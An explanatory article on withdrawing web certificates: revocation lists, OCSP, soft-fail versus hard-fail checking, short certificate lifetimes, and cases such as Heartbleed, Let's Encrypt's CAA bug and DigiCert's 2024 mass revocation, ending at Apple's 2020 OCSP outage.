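# Certificate revocation, short-lived certificates and expiring licenses for AI chips

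## Certificates and the two ways to withdraw them

A digital certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular website or device. Software should trust it only between the two dates it contains. Browsers check a certificate whenever they open an address that begins with "https". A certificate authority (CA), or issuer, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the website.

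Sometimes an issuer has to withdraw a certificate that has not yet expired, usually because somebody stole the secret key that goes with it or because the issuer should never have signed it. The issuer can revoke the certificate by announcing that nobody should trust it any longer, or it can keep lifetimes short and wait for the certificate to expire. The web has tried both methods on a very large scale. For most of the web's history, browsers did not reliably learn of revocations, and the industry has since moved towards better lists of revoked certificates and certificates that last weeks or days. People who want to control the use of advanced AI chips face a similar choice between a license that a chip must keep renewing and an order that cancels its permission.

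### What a browser checks

When a customer opens her bank's site at the made-up address bank.example, her browser and the bank's server communicate over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind https. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current specification, sets the goal of giving her a private, tamper-proof connection to the right server even if an attacker controls the whole network in between.

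The protocol uses pairs of keys. The holder signs messages with the private key and keeps it secret. Anyone can check those signatures with the matching public key but can't use that key to forge them. The certificate contains the bank's public key, and only the bank should hold the private one.

The browser opens the connection by sending a fresh random number and its half of a key exchange, and the server replies with the other half. Both sides compute the same secret from the two halves, which an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot do, and they encrypt everything after that. The browser does not yet know who it shares the secret with. The server therefore sends its certificate, followed by a signature made with its private key over a digest of all the messages so far. The browser checks the signature against the public key in the certificate and drops the connection if the two do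 not match. The certificate alone would not prove the server's identity, since anyone who has visited the site has a copy of it. A signature recorded from an earlier connection will not pass the check, because the digest covers the browser's new random number.

The browser then verifies the issuer's signature on the certificate, if necessary by following a short chain of signatures up to a root certificate that came with the browser or the operating system. It compares the name in the certificate with bank.example, and the two dates with the device's clock. None of these checks would reveal anything that happened after the issuer signed.

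An issuer often knows little about the applicant when it signs a certificate. For the most basic and most common kind, it confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name, typically by giving the applicant a random value and checking that it appears in the domain's public records or on a page of the site. Fotouhi Tehrani, Osterweil and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* that issuers generally face no restriction on which names they sign for, so any one of them can certify any website. Even if the bank chooses its issuer carefully, it still depends on every other issuer the browser trusts.

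*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) describes a certificate as a cache, a stored copy of information that was correct when it was stored but may since have become outdated. The certificate's lifetime limits how long it can remain in use after that happens. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, limits that lifetime to 200 days for certificates issued since 15 March 2026 (*Latest Baseline Requirements*).

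### Why a certificate may have to go early

The most obvious reason to withdraw a certificate is a stolen private key. The CA/Browser Forum counts a key as compromised once an unauthorized person has had access to it, whether or not that person used it. Software flaws can also expose keys. In April 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, made many server operators fear that outsiders had read their keys. They replaced the keys in large numbers, but the old certificates stayed valid. Carelessness exposes keys more steadily. In *Private Key Leaks in the Wild*, Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026) compared 945,560 private keys that people had left public, in code on GitHub or in software packages on Docker Hub, with the public logs in which issuers record their certificates. They matched 42,690 keys to certificates, and 2,622 of those keys still had a valid certificate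 on 12 September 2025. Many of the unmatched keys had never been used for a website, so the low match rate does not show that website keys seldom leak.

Wrongful issuance is rarer and can do more harm per certificate. *An Empirical Survey on the Early Adoption of DNS Certification Authority Authorization* recalls a case in which

 an attacker broke into an issuer and produced a certificate for Google's main domain and the names under it. According to that 2018 survey, the certificate then served to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Google's own keys were never at risk in this case. The browsers accepted the certificate because an issuer on their list had signed it.

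A domain can also change hands. If one person registers foo.com, obtains a certificate and then lets the registration lapse, the next owner gets the name but the previous owner still has a working key for it. Ma and colleagues point out that someone could do this deliberately and cheaply by buying a domain, getting a certificate for the longest term on offer, and returning the domain for a full refund. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) followed 675,000 certificates that had outlived their domains' registrations. About 33,000 of them overlapped with a new registration, and for 7,300, at least one server still presented the old certificate after the domain had a new owner, for a median of 49 days.

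Something similar happens when a site leaves a hosting company that managed its certificate. The domain keeps its owner, but the company still has the private key. Until the certificate expires, the company or anyone who gets the key from it can impersonate the site, and *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) notes that visitors' browsers cannot detect the misuse. In data for 2016 to 2023, Ma and colleagues found about 7,700 newly affected domains a day from such departures, against 1,200 from changes of ownership and 300 from compromised keys. These figures count opportunities for misuse, and the researchers had no data on how often it happened. Compromised keys probably deserve the most attention despite being the smallest category, because a thief is more worrying than a hosting company with a reputation to protect.

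Many withdrawals are harmless, such as when an operator replaces a key on schedule or closes a site. The reason codes for revocations do not separate these cases well from the dangerous ones. For example, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asks certificate holders to pick the code "cessationOfOperation" both when they shut down a website and when they no longer own one of its domain names.

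### What a thief needs besides the key

Under the current version of TLS, a stolen private key cannot decrypt old recordings of traffic if both sides erased the secrets that encrypted each connection, as Rescorla requires for this protection. The key is used only for signing, and those secrets are separate from it. Earlier versions of TLS permitted a mode without this protection.

So the thief has to impersonate the bank live, by receiving the customer's connection in the bank's place, presenting the bank's certificate (a public document) and signing with the stolen key. The thief can then open a second connection to the real bank and pass pages back and forth, reading the customer's password without her noticing. The thief must get between the customer and the bank to do this. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser,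 describes the positions that make it possible. An attacker close to the user may run a fake Wi-Fi access point or work inside her internet provider. A state that controls the cables crossing its border can do the same to everyone in the country. Other attackers may be close to the bank's servers, or may persuade the company that manages the bank's domain name to point it at a different machine, which is known as DNS hijacking.

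The attacker's position also matters after the key is stolen. An attacker near the user, or a state, can intercept all of her traffic, including any message that a certificate has been revoked, while one near the bank's servers can't intercept her other connections. A DNS hijacker hardly needs the stolen key, because controlling the domain is enough to pass the issuer's check and get a new certificate for their own key. If the bank has that certificate revoked, the hijacker can go to another issuer.

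A stolen key is useful only to an attacker who can intercept traffic, so revocation has to work against those attackers. Many of them can also block notice of the revocation.

### Revocation, expiry and the exposure window

Revocation works only if a message reaches the client, meaning the browser or other software that checks the certificate. If the message is lost or an attacker blocks it, the client goes on trusting the certificate. Expiry needs no such message, because the certificate itself contains an end date signed by the issuer. The holder needs a renewal to continue past that date, so the issuer can withdraw trust by withholding the renewal. An attacker can't make an expired certificate valid again by blocking traffic.

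Expiry can harm honest operators, because a failed renewal takes a well-run site offline, whereas a lost revocation message does it no harm.

The exposure window is the time during which clients still accept a credential that they should no longer trust. Suppose that the bank's certificate is valid for the full 200 days, from 1 June through 17 December 2026, and that a thief copies the private key on 10 July. The bank's staff discover the theft on 20 July and report it. The issuer revokes the certificate on 21 July, and the customer's browser receives the revocation notice on 22 July and starts refusing the certificate. Her exposure window is twelve days, ten of which passed before anybody at the bank knew. Another customer's browser never receives the notice and accepts the certificate until it expires on 17 December, so his window is 160 days. Each client's window closes when that client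 acts on the revocation or when the certificate expires, whichever comes first.

Had the bank used seven-day certificates with a new key each time, the copied key would have stopped working by 17 July at the latest, for both customers and three days before the staff noticed anything. (A thief who still had access to the server could of course have copied the next key as well.)

The bank needs a new key because, if it renews its certificate in December with the old one, the thief's copy will work with the new certificate too. Operators often reuse keys this way. Ferry and colleagues found one private key behind 4,614 certificates over three years. They also traced 1,888 keys that still had a valid certificate to GitHub. For about a fifth of these, the newest certificate was set to expire at least two years after the leak. Certificates issued in those years could last at most 398 days, so the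 owners must have kept renewing with a key that anyone could download.

### The five steps of a revocation

Expiry needs little more than a date and a clock. Revocation depends on several people and machines in turn:

1. Notice: somebody has to learn that the certificate should go, and tell the issuer. The holder usually does this, but CA/Browser Forum rules also let browser makers and other outsiders file reports.
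2. Decision: the issuer has to judge the evidence and act on it, within 24 hours if it shows that the private key is compromised.
3. Publication: the issuer has to put out a signed record that the certificate is no longer good.
4. Delivery: the record has to reach the clients.
5. Reaction: each client has to refuse the certificate, and its makers have to settle beforehand what it does when no news arrives.

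In the bank's case, the notice took ten days and the other four steps took two days. The first three steps went just as well for the customer whose browser never received news of the revocation, but they did not help him.

The delivery of revocation information to browsers has received the most engineering work. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (Chuat, Abdou and colleagues, 2019) sorts the designs by who supplies that information. The browser can fetch it from the issuer, the web server can attach a recent status to the connection, the browser's maker can send it with software updates, or a device on the network can supply it. One research proposal of the last kind uses FM radio to send revocations to a receiver on the local network.

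Of the steps in revocation, the issuer has least control over the client's reaction. Under the rules that bind issuers to a 24-hour deadline, whoever relies on a certificate only "should" check its status. A browser that cannot get an answer will usually accept the certificate anyway. Chuat and colleagues regard this policy, called soft-fail, as effectively the same as not checking.

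## Deciding to revoke a certificate and publishing the decision

When the staff of bank.example discover on 20 July that somebody has copied their private key, they can ask the issuer in writing to revoke the certificate. The issuer must do so within 24 hours, even if the staff give no reason. Revocation is harder when the holder doesn't ask for it, or when the issuer made a mistake in issuing the certificate and the holder would rather keep it.

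### Who can ask, and what counts as proof

The Baseline Requirements, the CA/Browser Forum's (2026) rulebook for issuers, set out this procedure. The Forum circulated a new draft in September 2026. Outsiders as well as the holder may report a certificate, and the issuer must be able to respond at any hour. Within 24 hours of receiving a report, the issuer must investigate and send preliminary findings to both the reporter and the holder.

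The rules call for evidence that a key was stolen but don't specify its form. The person reporting the theft can use the key to sign a message that the issuer chooses, and the issuer can check the signature against the public key in the certificate. This is safer than sending the private key, which would expose it to another party. Sometimes the public key alone is enough evidence. A bug in Debian Linux once caused it to generate keys from a set so small that anyone can look them up, and issuers must refuse those keys.

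Often nobody can prove that a key was stolen. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let an attacker read a server's memory up to 64 kilobytes at a time, and OpenSSL kept no record of the requests. An operator could show that someone might have taken the key, but not that anyone had. Today's rules give an issuer five days to revoke a certificate after it learns of a proven method that exposes the key to compromise, which would probably cover such a bug.

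Once an issuer learns that an unauthorized person has obtained a private key, it must revoke every certificate it has signed for the matching public key. It must also refuse later requests to certify a key reported to it as compromised. Both duties matter because operators often reuse keys. But another issuer may not know about the report, so a careless operator could still get a new certificate for the same key from that issuer.

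### One day or five

The deadline depends on the cause. So does the reason code, a short standard label that the issuer can publish next to the serial number of the revoked certificate. The main causes are:

| What the issuer learns | Deadline | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| The holder wants the certificate revoked and gives no reason | 24 hours | none |
| The holder never authorized the original request | 24 hours | privilegeWithdrawn |
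| Somebody has compromised the private key, or can easily compute it from the public key | 24 hours | keyCompromise |
| The issuer's check of who controlled the domain is unreliable | 24 hours | superseded |
| The certificate breaks the issuing rules in some other way | 5 days | superseded |
| Somebody misused the certificate, or information in it is wrong | 5 days | privilegeWithdrawn |
| The holder has lost the legal right to use the domain name | 5 days | cessationOfOperation |
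| The method that generated the key was flawed | 5 days | keyCompromise |

The issuer should try to revoke the certificate within 24 hours even when the rules allow five days. Neither deadline applies to short-lived certificates, which last so few days that issuers may choose whether to offer revocation for them.

The deadline for revoking a certificate runs from when the issuer learns of the problem, so the ten days before anyone at the bank noticed the theft do not count. An issuer that wrongly signed a certificate in January and learns of it in June still meets the deadline if it revokes the certificate within days.

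The issuer has some discretion over when to revoke a certificate, but it cannot go past the deadline. In choosing the date, it should weigh how serious the problem is, how revocation would affect the holder and the site's visitors, and how many people have complained and who they are. For example, a police officer's report of a criminal site should count for more than a complaint from a shopper whose parcel never came. DigiCert, a large commercial issuer, tells its customers that the same deadlines apply whether it is revoking one certificate or many at once.

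### Putting the decision on record

To revoke the bank's certificate, the issuer adds its serial number to a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file at a public web address. It must publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. Even if nothing has changed, it must publish a new list every seven days, or every four if some of its certificates lack an address for OCSP, the protocol clients use to ask the issuer about a single certificate. When a case starts with a report, the revocation deadline covers the whole period from the report to the published revocation, so the issuer can't spend one day deciding and a second day publishing.

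Revocation is permanent. The rules don't let issuers suspend a certificate, and a revoked certificate must stay on the revocation list until it expires. If an issuer revokes a certificate by mistake, the customer needs a new one.

After a certificate expires, the issuer may delete its revocation entry, and most do so quickly. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (Korzhitskii, 2021) followed about a million revoked certificates that expired in the spring of 2020. Within three days of expiry, Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer, stopped reporting its certificates as revoked. Thirteen other issuers changed the status of 589 certificates from "revoked" back to "good". This does little harm to website visitors, since browsers reject expired certificates anyway. But anyone who wants to check a year later whether an issuer revoked a certificate on time needs saved copies of the revocation lists.

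### Heartbleed and the operators who never asked

The public announcement of the Heartbleed bug on 7 April 2014 reached all operators at once, so researchers could measure how they decide whether to revoke certificates. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used roughly weekly scans of the whole internet to see which certificates the million most popular websites presented. They could also tell from a server's responses whether it had run the faulty software before its operator repaired it, with a false positive rate of 1.9 percent.

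They found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have stolen. Three weeks after the announcement, operators had replaced 26.7 percent of them and revoked fewer than 13 percent. After sixteen weeks, the shares had risen only to about 30 and 14 percent.

Operators who did respond often failed to revoke their old certificates. The researchers identified 36,781 certificates that operators had apparently replaced because of the bug, excluding any that were close to expiry or that the site replaced regularly. Operators had not revoked 60 percent of these, so the new certificates did not stop anyone who had stolen the old keys. In 4.1 percent of the replacements, operators reused the old key, which defeated the purpose. Certificates lasted for years at the time, and some of those that operators had replaced but not revoked would have remained valid into 2020.

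The issuers' revocation lists did not cause the delay, since 95 percent were less than a day old when the researchers downloaded them. Revocations dropped every weekend, even in the first weeks after the announcement, which suggests that manual work slowed the process, although the data could not show whether it was customers or issuers who were not working. In an informal survey, a few administrators said that their servers held nothing sensitive or that they had repaired the software quickly. The second answer overlooks the two years that the flaw had already been in deployed software. Many issuers also charged operators to revoke a certificate.

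Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, counted more than 80,000 revocations in the week after the Heartbleed announcement. Netcraft's *Heartbleed certificate revocation tsunami yet to arrive* reported 22,000 to 30,000 revocations on a normal Monday, so unless the two counts used different methods, the week was unremarkable.

Browsers checked revocations poorly in those years, but Mutton argued that it was still worth asking an issuer to revoke a certificate, because the lists that browser makers were beginning to distribute drew on the issuers' lists. A certificate that nobody had revoked was unlikely ever to appear on either list.

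### Why the reason is often missing

Zhang and colleagues thought nearly all the Heartbleed revocations should have had the reason code for a compromised key. Only 1.18 percent did, and only 27.1 percent had any code at all. Both figures were higher than for other revocations (0.40 and 19.2 percent), so some operators did make the effort. The researchers concluded that the great majority of entries had the wrong code. I think that is too strong, because an operator who did not know whether anyone had taken the key could honestly have left the field empty.

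The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC061v4* (2023) added Mozilla's set of reason codes to the Baseline Requirements, with every vote in favor. A revocation entry still has no code if the holder asks for revocation without choosing one. The code "superseded" is also ambiguous even when everybody uses it correctly. Mozilla asks holders to choose it when they replace one certificate with another, and the Baseline Requirements assign it to certificates whose domain check failed. A browser maker with room for only the urgent revocations therefore can't tell whether an entry marked "superseded" records a routine replacement or means that a stranger has a certificate for the site.

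### When the issuer made the mistake

An issuer's own error can oblige it to revoke certificates that its customers still want to use. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates free of charge, found a bug in how it rechecked CAA records, which domain owners use to name the issuers that may certify their domains. Today's rules list a faulty CAA check among the causes for revocation within 24 hours. Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke over 3 million certificates but, according to Korzhitskii, revoked 1.7 million.

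Most of the gap consisted of certificates that websites were still using. Let's Encrypt revoked the certificates that holders had already replaced. It judged that breaking the remaining sites would do more harm than letting their certificates expire within 90 days.

Korzhitskii's figures fit that account. Let's Encrypt revoked 72 percent of the listed certificates that expired between 2 March and 1 April (about 773,000, with about 297,000 not revoked), compared with fewer than 60 percent of the whole list. The expiring certificates were in their last month, by which time most operators' software has already fetched a replacement.

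DigiCert faced a tighter deadline in July 2024. It had left out an underscore from a value that some customers placed in their domain's public records to prove they controlled the domain. The underscore ensures that the value cannot match a real domain name. The chance of a match was tiny, but the check broke the rules, so the 24-hour deadline applied. DigiCert told about 6,800 customers to replace some 83,000 certificates within a day. One of them, the health-payments company Alegeus, obtained a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Utah to stop DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert then gave customers in exceptional circumstances until 3 August, four days past the original deadline.

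Both issuers hesitated when revocation would have taken working websites offline. Fear of losing paying customers may have influenced DigiCert, but it can't explain Let's Encrypt's decision, since its customers pay nothing.

### The case for delay

Issuers have a reasonable defense for revoking late. In both events the error was procedural, and almost all the certificates belonged to the right people. Revoking them on time would have caused certain and immediate harm, possibly to hospitals or payment systems, to remove a small risk. Many browsers ignore revocations, but this doesn't affect the defense, because in those browsers a revocation neither protects users nor cuts them off from the site.

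The problem with this defense is that the issuer is judging its own mistake. When a domain check has failed, the issuer no longer has the evidence to tell the rightful holders from an impostor, and it can seldom recover it in a day. An exception also weakens the next deadline, because customers who expect extra time have less reason to prepare for a quick replacement. The defense is much weaker for a stolen key, where delay helps an identifiable attacker. It is strongest when a certificate has a formal defect but there is no doubt about who holds it, and most such certificates already fall under the five-day deadline.

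Since 1 December 2025, issuers have had to state in their published policies that they have a mass revocation plan and test it every year. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) introduced this requirement, which Mozilla already had for issuers that Firefox trusts. Twenty-nine issuers voted for it and one, Entrust, abstained. A plan must set measurable thresholds for when it takes effect, assign roles, keep customers' contact details current, and set target times for revoking and replacing certificates. Mozilla's *CA/Mass Revocation Events* includes a template that lists disruption to customers, financial loss and damage to trust as the risks to plan for.

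The annual test can be a tabletop exercise or a simulation, but it must not revoke certificates in use. Issuers have to show their plans to auditors but may keep them from everyone else, so customers cannot judge a plan's quality in advance. Issuers usually cannot install the new certificates themselves, so unless a customer's servers fetch replacements automatically, someone there has to read the warning and act on it before the deadline.

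## Asking the issuer: CRLs, OCSP and soft-fail

By 21 July the issuer has added the serial number of bank.example's certificate to its revocation list, but the customer's browser still has to get that information. In the oldest design, a browser that receives a certificate contacts the issuer and waits for the certificate's status before showing the page. It can download the issuer's whole list or request the status of that one certificate. Either way, the browser's makers have to decide what it does when the issuer doesn't respond.

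### Downloading the whole list

Nearly every certificate used to contain the web address of the CRL where the issuer would list it if it were revoked. The browser downloads that file, verifies the issuer's signature and checks that the list is current, using the date the CRL gives for the next update. It then searches for the certificate's serial number and refuses the connection if it finds it. Any intermediate certificates between the site's certificate and the root need the same check, but the root doesn't, because a browser maker withdraws a root by removing it from the software.

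A CRL normally travels over unencrypted HTTP. Over HTTPS, the browser would first have to check the certificate of the server that holds the list, as LevelBlue's *Defective By Design?*, a 2011 analysis of browser behavior, pointed out. The issuer's signature stops anyone from altering the list on the way, but not from blocking it.

The main drawback of CRLs is their size. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, downloaded 2,800 CRLs every day for six months. An entry took 38 bytes on average, and half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes. But the small lists covered few certificates, so browsers seldom needed them. For the median certificate, a browser had to fetch 51 KB to look up one serial number. The largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB. Issuers can split their lists to make them smaller, but GoDaddy's average certificate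 still pointed to a list of over 1 MB, even though GoDaddy had 322 lists. Browsers couldn't reuse most lists for long, because 95 percent expired within a day.

### Asking about one certificate

The protocol for this, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), dates from 1999. The current version for services with very large numbers of users is *The Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile for High-Volume Environments*, which Ito, Wilson and colleagues published in February 2026.

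The certificate contains the address of the issuer's OCSP server, called the responder. The browser sends the responder the certificate's serial number, along with digests of the issuer's name and public key, because two issuers may use the same serial number. The responder returns one of three statuses. "Good" means the issuer has not revoked the certificate, but the browser must still check the certificate's validity dates. "Revoked" means the browser should refuse it, and "unknown" means the responder has no information about it.

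The response also contains a time at which the issuer knew the status to be correct and a time by which it will have newer information. The browser must reject the response if its clock shows a time outside that period. It must also verify the signature, either with the issuer's key or with a separate certificate that the issuer has given to the responder. That certificate could need a status check too, which would create an endless loop of checks. Ito and colleagues recommend that it contain a marker telling browsers to skip the check, and that the issuer keep its lifetime fairly short.

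Because a response remains valid for a while, the issuer can sign it once and give the same copy to everyone who asks. Browsers and intermediate servers can store it too. According to Netcraft, responses were typically valid for a week. If the bank's issuer signed a week-long "good" response on 20 July, it would pass every check until 27 July, even though the issuer revoked the certificate on 21 July. Anyone who saved a copy could present it during the six days after the revocation.

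A nonce, a number used only once, would prevent this. The browser puts it in its request and expects it in the signed response, so an old response can't match. But the responder would then have to sign a new response for every request. Ito and colleagues advise browsers in large deployments to leave the nonce out. They say a browser that does send one should still accept a response without it, as long as the dates are current. They acknowledge that this allows an attacker to replay an old response, and they rely on short validity periods and accurate clocks to limit the damage. A browser whose clock runs slow may accept an expired response.

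Issuers didn't always keep validity periods short. In the 2018 paper *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, Chung, Lok and colleagues found 11 responders whose responses were valid for over a month, and one response was valid for 1,251 days. Another 45 responders gave no end date. A browser that follows the 2026 version must reject a response without an end date.

### Delay and privacy

An OCSP request and its response usually total less than 1 KB, far less than a typical CRL. OCSP's overall saving is slightly smaller than this size difference, because one CRL covers many sites until it expires, while a browser needs a new OCSP response for every certificate it hasn't seen recently. A single connection can take several requests, since the browser needs to check the intermediate certificates too.

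Browser makers worried more about the delay than about the amount of data. A browser shouldn't send a password or run a page's code until it knows that the certificate is good, so the user waits for the issuer as well as for the site. In 2012 the median successful check took about 300 milliseconds and the mean was nearly a second, according to ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by Adam Langley of Google. The gap suggests that a minority of checks were very slow.

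Later figures are lower. Chung and colleagues cite a median of 20 milliseconds from 2016, when content delivery networks, which keep copies of files on servers close to users, handled 94 percent of the requests. Mozilla's *CRLite* reported in 2025 that OCSP requests held up a connection in Firefox for a median of 100 milliseconds. The methods probably differed, so the numbers don't show that OCSP became slower after 2016. Mozilla also reported that the median time to set up an encrypted connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as Firefox moved 80 percent of its revocation checks to a list stored on the user's device.

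OCSP also reveals which sites people visit. The issuer receives the user's IP address and a certificate's serial number, and it knows which website that certificate belongs to. Requests are usually unencrypted, so the internet provider or Wi-Fi operator can also read the serial number and look it up in public certificate logs. Downloading a CRL reveals much less, because the same file serves visitors to many sites. Mozilla called the privacy leak the main reason for OCSP's decline, and planned to stop using OCSP for the most basic kind of certificate starting with Firefox 142.

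### When the issuer doesn't answer

A browser that can't obtain a certificate's status can either accept the certificate (soft-fail) or refuse it (hard-fail). Liu and colleagues note that the technical standard for certificates labels the status "undetermined" in this case but doesn't specify what the browser should do.

Most browsers chose soft-fail. Langley argued on ImperialViolet that this made online checks useless. His argument has three steps:

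1. To use a stolen key against a website's visitors, an attacker must be able to intercept their traffic to the site.
2. An attacker who can do that can usually also block the browser's request to the issuer.
3. A soft-failing browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

An attacker can't forge a "good" response but can simply discard the request, and a soft-fail check accepts the certificate when no response arrives. The check therefore fails during an attack even though it works on ordinary days, which is why Langley compared it in a 2012 post to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

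OCSP also has a timing weakness. Once the bank has installed a new certificate, its server no longer presents the old one, so the customer's browser has no reason to ask about the old one until the thief presents it. By then the thief controls the connection and only has to block the issuer for the length of the attack. CRLs are slightly better in this respect. If the customer visited another site covered by the same list that morning, her browser may already have a copy that includes the old certificate's serial number, and the thief can't remove that copy.

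### Attackers who can't block the request

An attacker must intercept traffic to misuse a website's certificate, but can email signed software to a victim whose network they have no access to. ImperialViolet therefore makes an exception for signed software. Even a soft-fail check is worthwhile there, because the attacker would have to get into the victim's network to block it.

The claim that an interceptor can also block the status request is weaker, because it fails for attackers near the bank's servers and for DNS hijackers. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, a 2014 page by the programmer Steve Gibson, based its case on these attackers, arguing that soft-fail is enough against anyone who cannot block the check.

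Langley answered that the attacker can save a "good" response from before the revocation and have the fake site send it with the certificate, so the browser doesn't contact the issuer. Legitimate websites also send responses with their certificates, to spare visitors the request (OCSP stapling). Langley's second answer was that a DNS hijacker can get a new certificate anyway.

Both answers assume a well-prepared attacker. Saving a response is easy, since responders answer anyone who asks, but the copy expires, typically within a week. A new certificate is also easy to get, but it now usually leaves an entry in the public logs, where the bank may notice it, while reusing the stolen certificate leaves no new entry. So soft-fail checking did some good against attackers near the server who were careless or whose attacks outlasted their saved response. Gibson was right that such attackers exist,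 though neither he nor Langley said how many there are. Attackers near the user may be more common, because running a fake access point takes little more than a laptop, and Langley's argument holds for them.

### What browsers did in 2015

The argument also depends on how browsers behaved, which Liu and colleagues tested. They installed their own root certificate in 30 combinations of browser and operating system and set up 244 test sites, each with its own certificates. The sites varied in the number of intermediate certificates, in whether the certificates pointed to a CRL, an OCSP responder or both, and in whether the issuer had supposedly checked the owner's legal identity (extended validation). Some sites had a revoked certificate. For others, the researchers made the revocation status unobtainable, for example by leaving the responder's address without a working server. A script tried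 to load a file from each site, and if the file failed to load, the browser had refused the certificate.

For ordinary certificates, with default settings and at least one intermediate certificate, the results for the site's own certificate were:

| Browser | Site's certificate revoked | Status unobtainable |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 on Mac and Windows | accepts | accepts |
| Firefox 40 | refuses if the certificate has an OCSP address | accepts |
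| Opera 31 | refuses | accepts |
| Safari 6 to 8 | refuses | accepts |
| Internet Explorer 7 to 9 | refuses | accepts |
| Internet Explorer 10 | refuses | warns and lets the user choose |
| Internet Explorer 11 | refuses | refuses |
| Safari on iPhones; Chrome and the standard browser on Android; Internet Explorer on Windows Phone | accepts | accepts |

Chrome made the online checks only for extended validation certificates and in a few cases involving intermediates. For other certificates, it relied on a short list of revocations that Google sent in advance. The researchers concluded that no mobile browser checked for revocation, but they couldn't install their root certificate in Firefox for Android, which GRC had credited with full checking a year earlier.

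Internet Explorer 11 used hard-fail, contrary to Langley's remark in 2014 that everyone used soft-fail, so hard-fail was possible in a mass-market browser. But the browser still accepted a certificate if it couldn't get the status of an intermediate further up the chain. Several browsers, including Chrome and Safari, treated an "unknown" response as "good".

Some server operators neglected revocation too. In March 2015, more than 0.6 percent of the certificates that servers were presenting had already been revoked, including one on an Apple server and one on a server of the US government's trade department. If visitors' browsers had refused these certificates, the operators would have heard within hours. According to Liu and colleagues, operators saw no need to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers saw no need to check because operators rarely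 revoked.

### Why browsers didn't refuse

Hard-fail would close the gap that soft-fail leaves open. Until 2011, Chrome used it for sites with an HSTS policy, which tells browsers to connect only over https. If the revocation check failed on one of these sites, Chrome refused the connection. Langley (2011) announced the end of this rule in *Revocation check failures for HSTS sites*. Several Google services had adopted HSTS or were about to, and he found it unacceptable that a failure at the company that issued Google's certificates could take them offline.

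Every other site has the same problem. An issuer's responder would become a single point of failure for all the issuer's customers, and criminals could take down many sites by flooding that one service. Issuers would have to pay to defend against these attacks. OCSP requests are unsigned, so a responder can't easily tell an attacker's requests from a browser's.

Hard-fail causes a different problem on public Wi-Fi. A hotel network often shows guests a login page over https and blocks everything else until they log in. The browser can't reach the issuer to check the login page's certificate, so with hard-fail the guest could never log in. A browser could make an exception for networks that appear to work this way, but an attacker could set up a fake access point that looks like a hotel's.

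The third objection is the number of false alarms. Cloudflare's *High-reliability OCSP stapling and why it matters* warns that people who often see false security warnings learn to click past them. Real attacks with revoked certificates are rare, so even a reliable responder would cause far more false warnings than true ones. If 1.7 percent of status requests failed, a user whose browser made 30 requests a day would see a false warning about every other day.

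The figure of 1.7 percent comes from Chung and colleagues, who measured how often responders were available. Every hour from 25 April to 4 September 2018, they queried 536 responders from six places around the world about 14,634 certificates. Their averages for individual places range from 2.2 percent in Virginia to 5.7 percent in São Paulo. The overall figure of 1.7 percent can't be lower than all of these unless it was calculated differently, so the true rate is uncertain. At least 211 responders, more than a third, had an outage visible from at least one place. Two never answered. One responder that persistently failed from São Paulo covered a certificate of the American bank Wells Fargo.

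These averages probably overstate how often an ordinary user would have met a failure. The researchers tested at most 50 certificates per responder, which gave a small issuer's neglected server as much weight as the server of an issuer with millions of customers. In about 60 hours of logs from Akamai, a large content delivery network, every request to some 20 responders succeeded. But large issuers had outages too. On 25 April, Comodo's responders failed for two hours when contacted from Oregon, Sydney and Seoul. About 163,000 of the million most popular websites depended on them. With hard-fail, anyone in the affected places without a stored response would have been unable to reach those sites. In August an outage at DigiCert affected 77,000 popular sites for five hours, but only from Seoul.

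Liu and colleagues still thought hard-fail was the better choice. They argued that issuers can reduce the danger of a single point of failure by distributing CRLs and OCSP responses through content delivery networks, and that customers would put pressure on an issuer whose failures blocked their sites. GRC reported that it had run Firefox with the optional hard-fail setting since the feature first appeared and had no problems. That is one organization's experience, and GRC also mentioned complaints that the equivalent Windows setting produced false warnings, especially on Google's sites. More reliable responders would have weakened the objection about outages but would not have helped the hotel guest.

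As a compromise, Opera 11 loaded the page after a failed check but removed the sign that the connection was encrypted, and LevelBlue suggested that other browsers do the same. This would have kept sites accessible while giving alert users a hint. But it relies on people noticing that a small symbol is missing, and in hotels the symbol would have been missing even when there was no attack.

### When Apple's responder slowed down

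Even Langley favored online checks for signed software, and Apple's Macs use them. When someone opens an app, macOS may use OCSP to check whether Apple has revoked the certificate the developer used to sign it.

On the afternoon of 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, Mac users found that their apps took minutes to open or didn't open at all. People who had not installed Big Sur had the same trouble, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple’s CDN* (2020). Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, used a network monitor to trace the delays to trustd, a background process that was trying to reach Apple's OCSP responder. The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020) puts the outage at about an hour from 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, while The Eclectic Light Company's *Is Apple keeping its promises over online OCSP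 certificate checks?* (2021) describes one of several hours.

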